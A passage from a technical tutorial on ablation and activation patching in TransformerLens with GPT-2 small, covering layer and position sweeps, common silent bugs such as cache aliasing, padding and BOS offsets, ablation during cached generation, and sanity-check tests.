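hook_fn = partial(resample, pos=POS, source=cache, rows=rows)
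logits = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[(SITE, hook_fn)])
```

The program draws `rows` outside the hook function because, if `resample` drew its own donors and a researcher attached it at several layers, each layer would receive values from a different prompt. The donors come from a reference set because permuting the test prompts with `torch.randperm`, though it seems simpler, would leave an average of one prompt with its own value, whatever the batch size.

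For directional ablation, the reference cache can also supply a direction. In the even-numbered prompts the giver is the second person named, and in the odd-numbered ones the first:

```
acts = cache[SITE][:, POS]                       # (24, 768)
d = acts[0::2].mean(0) - acts[1::2].mean(0)      # (768,)
u = d / d.norm()
m = (acts @ u).mean()                            # average projection, one number
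```

Each name is the giver three times in each group, so differences between the names largely cancel, and the direction mainly reflects whether the repeated name came first or second. The direction is a rough estimate because each group has only 12 prompts.

A single head needs a different hook point, where the tensor has a separate dimension for heads:

```
def ablate_head(z, hook, head, pos, value=0.0):  # z: (24, 15, 12, 64)
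    z = z.clone()
    z[:, pos, head] = value                      # a number or a (64,) mean
    return z

hook_fn = partial(ablate_head, head=9, pos=-1)
logits = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.8.attn.hook_z", hook_fn)])
```

This zeroes head 9 in layer 8 at the final position only. That head lowers the logit of the repeated name. The 70M model has only six layers, so `run_with_hooks` would skip this hook on that model without a warning.

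If the word to ablate is at a different position in each prompt, `pos` becomes a tensor with one entry per prompt, and the hook should index with `x[torch.arange(len(x)), pos]`. Indexing with `x[:, pos]` would ablate every position listed in `pos` in every prompt.

### Sweeping over layers and positions

To find out where the model holds the information, a researcher can repeat the ablation at every layer and position:

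```
sites = [f"blocks.{l}.hook_in" for l in range(model.cfg.n_layers)]
_, ref = model.run_with_cache(ref_tokens, names_filter=sites)
means = {s: ref[s].mean(dim=0) for s in sites}   # 12 tensors of shape (15, 768)

effects = torch.zeros(len(sites), tokens.shape[1])             # (12, 15)
for l, site in enumerate(sites):
    for p in range(tokens.shape[1]):
        hook_fn = partial(mean_ablate, pos=p, means=means)
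        logits = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[(site, hook_fn)])
        effects[l, p] = (logit_diff(logits) - baseline).mean()
```

This takes 180 runs. Some of the results are known in advance, which makes the sweep a good test of the code:

- Columns 0 and 1 must be zero at every layer. The beginning token and "When" are the same in all prompts, and no later word can affect them, so the mean equals the normal state.
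- In row 0 the stream contains only token embeddings, so the effect must be zero except at positions 2, 4 and 10, where the names are.
- The entry for row 0 and position 10 must be exactly minus the average baseline. Once the ablation replaces the repeated name's embedding, the two prompts of each pair are identical, and their logit differences cancel.

Small deviations from rounding are normal. A larger one points to a mistake in the positions, the means or the metric.

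TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* runs the reverse sweep on GPT-2 small, copying states from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted one. The logit difference was 4.276 on the normal prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one, and the notebook rescales each result so that these become 1 and 0:

```
(patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted)
```

A patched logit difference of 0.769 would thus score 0.5. Only the second occurrence of the name mattered until heads in layers 7 and 8 moved the information to the final token. The change appears one row later in the plot, in rows 8 and 9, because each row shows the effect of patching the stream before the corresponding layer writes to it. The rows of `effects` are offset by one in the same way.

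For one prompt, all the positions can share a single run. The trick is to make 15 copies of the prompt and ablate a different position in each:

```
copies = tokens[:1].repeat(15, 1)                # (15, 15)
i = torch.arange(15)

def diagonal(x, hook):                           # (15, 15, 768)
    x = x.clone()
    x[i, i] = means[hook.name]                   # copy i loses position i
    return x
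```

The model still does the same amount of arithmetic, but a few large batches usually run faster than many small ones. The output has one row per position, so a metric for this version must use the first prompt's right and wrong tokens for every row.

### Code that runs but measures the wrong thing

Python raises an error if a tensor has an impossible shape, but many mistakes produce a valid shape and a plausible number. In a harmless example from the demo notebook, the text describes ablating head 7 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, but the code sets the index to 8. The loss rises from 3.999 to 5.453, and the output doesn't show which head was ablated.

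**Indexing the metric.** The notebook's logit-difference function uses `logits[0, -1]`, which is right for its single prompt but would measure only the first prompt in a batch of 24. Writing `last[:, right]` instead of `last[row, right]` is another easy mistake. It produces a (24, 24) tensor with every prompt's logit for every right answer. In this program the right and wrong answers contain the same names equally often, so the average difference would be zero with or without an ablation.

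**In-place edits to a cached tensor.** The cache stores activations without copying them. A patching hook that returns a cached tensor therefore gives the model the cache's own memory, and a second hook can overwrite it:

```
def patch(x, hook):
    return cache[hook.name]                      # no copy

def zero_last(x, hook):
    x[:, -1] = 0                                 # now writes into the cache
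    return x

model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[(SITE, patch), (SITE, zero_last)])
```

This run gives the intended result, but the last position in the cache is now zero, and every later patch inserts that zero. Returning `cache[hook.name].clone()` prevents this. Whether the bug appears can also depend on the hardware, because `run_with_cache(..., device="cpu")` copies the activations if the model is on a GPU, so in-place edits no longer reach the cached values, but makes no copy if the model is already on the CPU.

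**Loop variables.** Suppose a researcher prepares one hook function per head and runs them later:

```
hooks = []
for head in range(12):
    def zero_head(z, hook):                      # (24, 15, 12, 64)
        z = z.clone()
        z[:, :, head] = 0
        return z
    hooks.append(zero_head)
```

By the time the model calls any of these hooks, `head` is 11, so the usual symptom is twelve identical effects. Changing the first line of the function to `def zero_head(z, hook, head=head)` stores the value of `head` when each function is defined. TransformerLens uses the same fix in its source code, where a loop wraps each hook function in another. The code works without the fix if each function runs before the loop moves on, so the error often appears when someone tidies a working script.

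**Padding in the mean.** Prompts of different lengths need padding to fit into one tensor. Suppose an activation is 4 at every real token and 0 at padding, and two prompts have 10 and 6 tokens. Padding the second to 10 gives a mean of 64/20 = 3.2 instead of 4. The fix is to select the real tokens before averaging:

```
_, c = model.run_with_cache(texts, names_filter=SITE)          # texts: a list of strings
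acts = c[SITE]                                                 # (n, longest, 768)
length = torch.tensor([model.to_tokens(t).shape[1] for t in texts])        # (n,)
real = torch.arange(acts.shape[1]) > acts.shape[1] - length[:, None]       # (n, longest)
mean_all = acts[real].mean(dim=0)                              # (768,)
```

The Bridge left-pads the prompts in a list of strings and masks the padding, so each prompt's real tokens are at the end. The `>` also leaves out the beginning token, which `>=` would include.

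Unlike with strings, the Bridge adds no mask when it receives a tensor from `to_tokens`, which pads on the tokenizer's default side. If the padding is on the right, `logits[:, -1]` is the prediction after a padding token for all but the longest prompts, and if it is on the left, the real tokens attend to the padding. Passing `padding_side="left"` to `to_tokens` doesn't help, because in the June 2026 source the function doesn't pass that argument to the tokenizer. It is safer to pass strings, or to batch only prompts of equal length, as the main program does.

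**The beginning token shifts every later position by one.** In the first prompt, the second "John" is at position 9 without this token and 10 with it. According to the TransformerLens documentation, the token causes most off-by-one errors, and `prepend_bos=False` is advisable when tokenizing only part of a prompt, for instance to count the tokens before a word. A researcher can check the index by listing the tokens in order with `model.to_str_tokens(tokens[0])`.

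The setting can also differ between two runs on the same text. Given a single string, `run_with_cache` ignores `prepend_bos=False` and adds the BOS token, but `run_with_hooks` respects the setting. The cached run then has 15 positions and the ablated run has 14. Copying position 9 from one to the other puts the comma's state where the name's should be. The shapes still match because each state is a single vector. Tokenizing once and passing the same tensor to both methods avoids this misalignment.

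With `remove_batch_dim=True`, `run_with_hooks` drops the first dimension before calling the hook function, so `x[5] = 0` zeroes position 5. This works only for a single prompt. Given 24 prompts, `run_with_hooks` passes the full tensor without a warning, and `x[5] = 0` zeroes every position of prompt 5. Keeping the batch dimension and writing `x[:, 5] = 0` works in both cases.

Some means will be wrong if they were computed before a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()` and used after it, or if they were loaded from a file someone saved with a HookedTransformer, because the weights were processed differently. Residual stream means still work, because the raw and processed streams differ by the same constant in every entry and each LayerNorm subtracts it. But at `hook_z`, using a head's raw mean in a processed model counts the value bias twice.

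Recomputing the means after any change to the weights is the simplest fix. If that would take too long, a researcher can save one prompt's activation along with the means and compare it on loading:

```
site = "blocks.8.attn.hook_z"
_, c = model.run_with_cache(ref_tokens, names_filter=site)
torch.save({"mean": c[site].mean(0), "check": c[site][0]}, "means.pt")

# later, perhaps in another notebook
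saved = torch.load("means.pt")
_, now = model.run_with_cache(ref_tokens[:1], names_filter=site)
assert torch.allclose(now[site][0], saved["check"], rtol=1e-3, atol=1e-3)
```

### Ablation while the model writes text

After its first pass over the prompt, `generate` normally feeds the model only the newest token and reuses earlier keys and values from the key-value cache. An index such as `-1` therefore refers to a different token on every pass.

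Take the hook `x[:, -1] = 0` at `blocks.5.hook_in`, with a prompt that occupies positions 0 to 14. The table compares the default setting with `use_past_kv_cache=False`, which makes the model recompute the whole text each time:

| Pass | Tensor, with cache | Positions ablated so far that still count | Tensor, without cache | Positions ablated in this pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 15, 768) | 14 | (1, 15, 768) | 14 |
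| 2 | (1, 1, 768) | 14, 15 | (1, 16, 768) | 15 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 768) | 14, 15, 16 | (1, 17, 768) | 16 |

With the cache, the effects of the ablation accumulate over passes. After the first pass, the stored keys and values for position 14 in blocks 5 to 11 come from the zeroed state, and every later token attends to them. Those in blocks 0 to 4 are normal, because the model computed them before the hook acted. Removing the hook after the first pass doesn't change the stored keys and values. Without the cache, the second pass computes position 14 again without zeroing it, and only the newest token's state is zeroed.

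To ablate one fixed position during cached generation, the hook function has to keep track of how many positions have gone by:

```
def at_position(p, value):
    start = 0                                    # position of x[:, 0] in the full text
    def hook_fn(x, hook):                        # (1, 15, 768), then (1, 1, 768)
        nonlocal start
        i = p - start
        start += x.shape[1]
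        if 0 <= i < x.shape[1]:
            x = x.clone()
            x[:, i] = value
        return x
    return hook_fn

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(SITE, at_position(17, 0.0))]):
    out = model.generate(tokens[:1], max_new_tokens=20, do_sample=False)
```

This zeroes the state of the third new token. Each call to `generate` needs a fresh `at_position(...)`, because the old one keeps counting from where it stopped. To ablate only the prompt, a hook function can check that `x.shape[1]` is greater than 1, which works for any prompt of at least two tokens.

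By default, `generate` samples each token at random, so even two normal runs differ. Setting `do_sample=False` selects the most likely token every time. The normal and ablated runs may still produce different tokens, and once they do, their logits differ partly because the preceding text differs. To measure the effect of the ablation alone, a researcher can generate the text once without hooks, then compare a normal and an ablated forward pass over that text.

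With `return_cache=True`, TransformerLens runs the model once more over the finished text and returns the activations from that run. Hooks from a surrounding `model.hooks` block are still attached, and their positions now refer to the full text. With the `-1` hook and 20 new tokens, generation ablates positions 14 to 33. The extra run ablates only position 34, the last new token, which never goes through the model during generation, so the returned activations come from a different ablation than the one applied during generation.

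### Tests to run first

These tests take a few seconds and use the variables from the main program:

```
clean = model(tokens)                            # (24, 15, d_vocab)
same = partial(torch.allclose, rtol=1e-3, atol=1e-3)

def run(hook_fn):
    return model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[(SITE, hook_fn)])

# 1. A hook that returns its input changes nothing.
assert same(run(lambda x, hook: x), clean)

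# 2. The hook runs once, on a tensor of the expected shape.
calls = []
def count(x, hook):
    calls.append(tuple(x.shape))
run(count)
assert calls == [(24, 15, 768)]

# 3. With the whole stream at zero, every prompt and position gets the same logits.
flat = run(lambda x, hook: torch.zeros_like(x))
assert same(flat, flat[:1, :1].expand_as(flat))
assert not same(flat, clean)

# 4. Swapping the whole stream between prompts swaps their outputs.
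assert same(run(lambda x, hook: x.flip(0)), clean.flip(0))

# 5. A normal run afterwards matches the first one.
assert same(model(tokens), clean)
```

The first test checks that a hook that does nothing leaves the model's output unchanged. The first and last tests both pass if the hook's name is misspelt, because a hook that never runs also changes nothing. The second test catches a misspelt name.

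Tests 3 and 4 check for particular outputs, which is stricter than checking that the output changes. They pass only if `SITE` is the whole residual stream. At `blocks.5.attn.hook_out`, for example, the skip connection would still carry each prompt's own information, and both tests would fail. They are therefore a quick way to catch a hook on the wrong activation.

The fifth test checks that no ablation stayed on the model. An old hook at `SITE` also makes the test fail, because `clean` includes that hook's effect and the first call to `run` then removes the hook. An old hook anywhere else affects both normal runs and goes unnoticed, so it is safest to call `model.reset_hooks()` before computing `clean`. The test compares full logits because some changes don't affect logit differences. For example, turning on compatibility mode after the first run shifts all the logits at a position by the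 same amount.

A normal run can't reveal a damaged cache, since it doesn't use one. Comparing the cache before and after an ablation can:

```
before = cache[SITE].clone()                     # (24, 15, 768)
run(ablate)
assert torch.equal(cache[SITE], before)
```

Repeating the ablation and comparing the two results is less reliable. In the example with `patch` and `zero_last`, the second run inserts the zeros that the first run wrote into the cache, then zeroes the same position again, so both runs give the same output.
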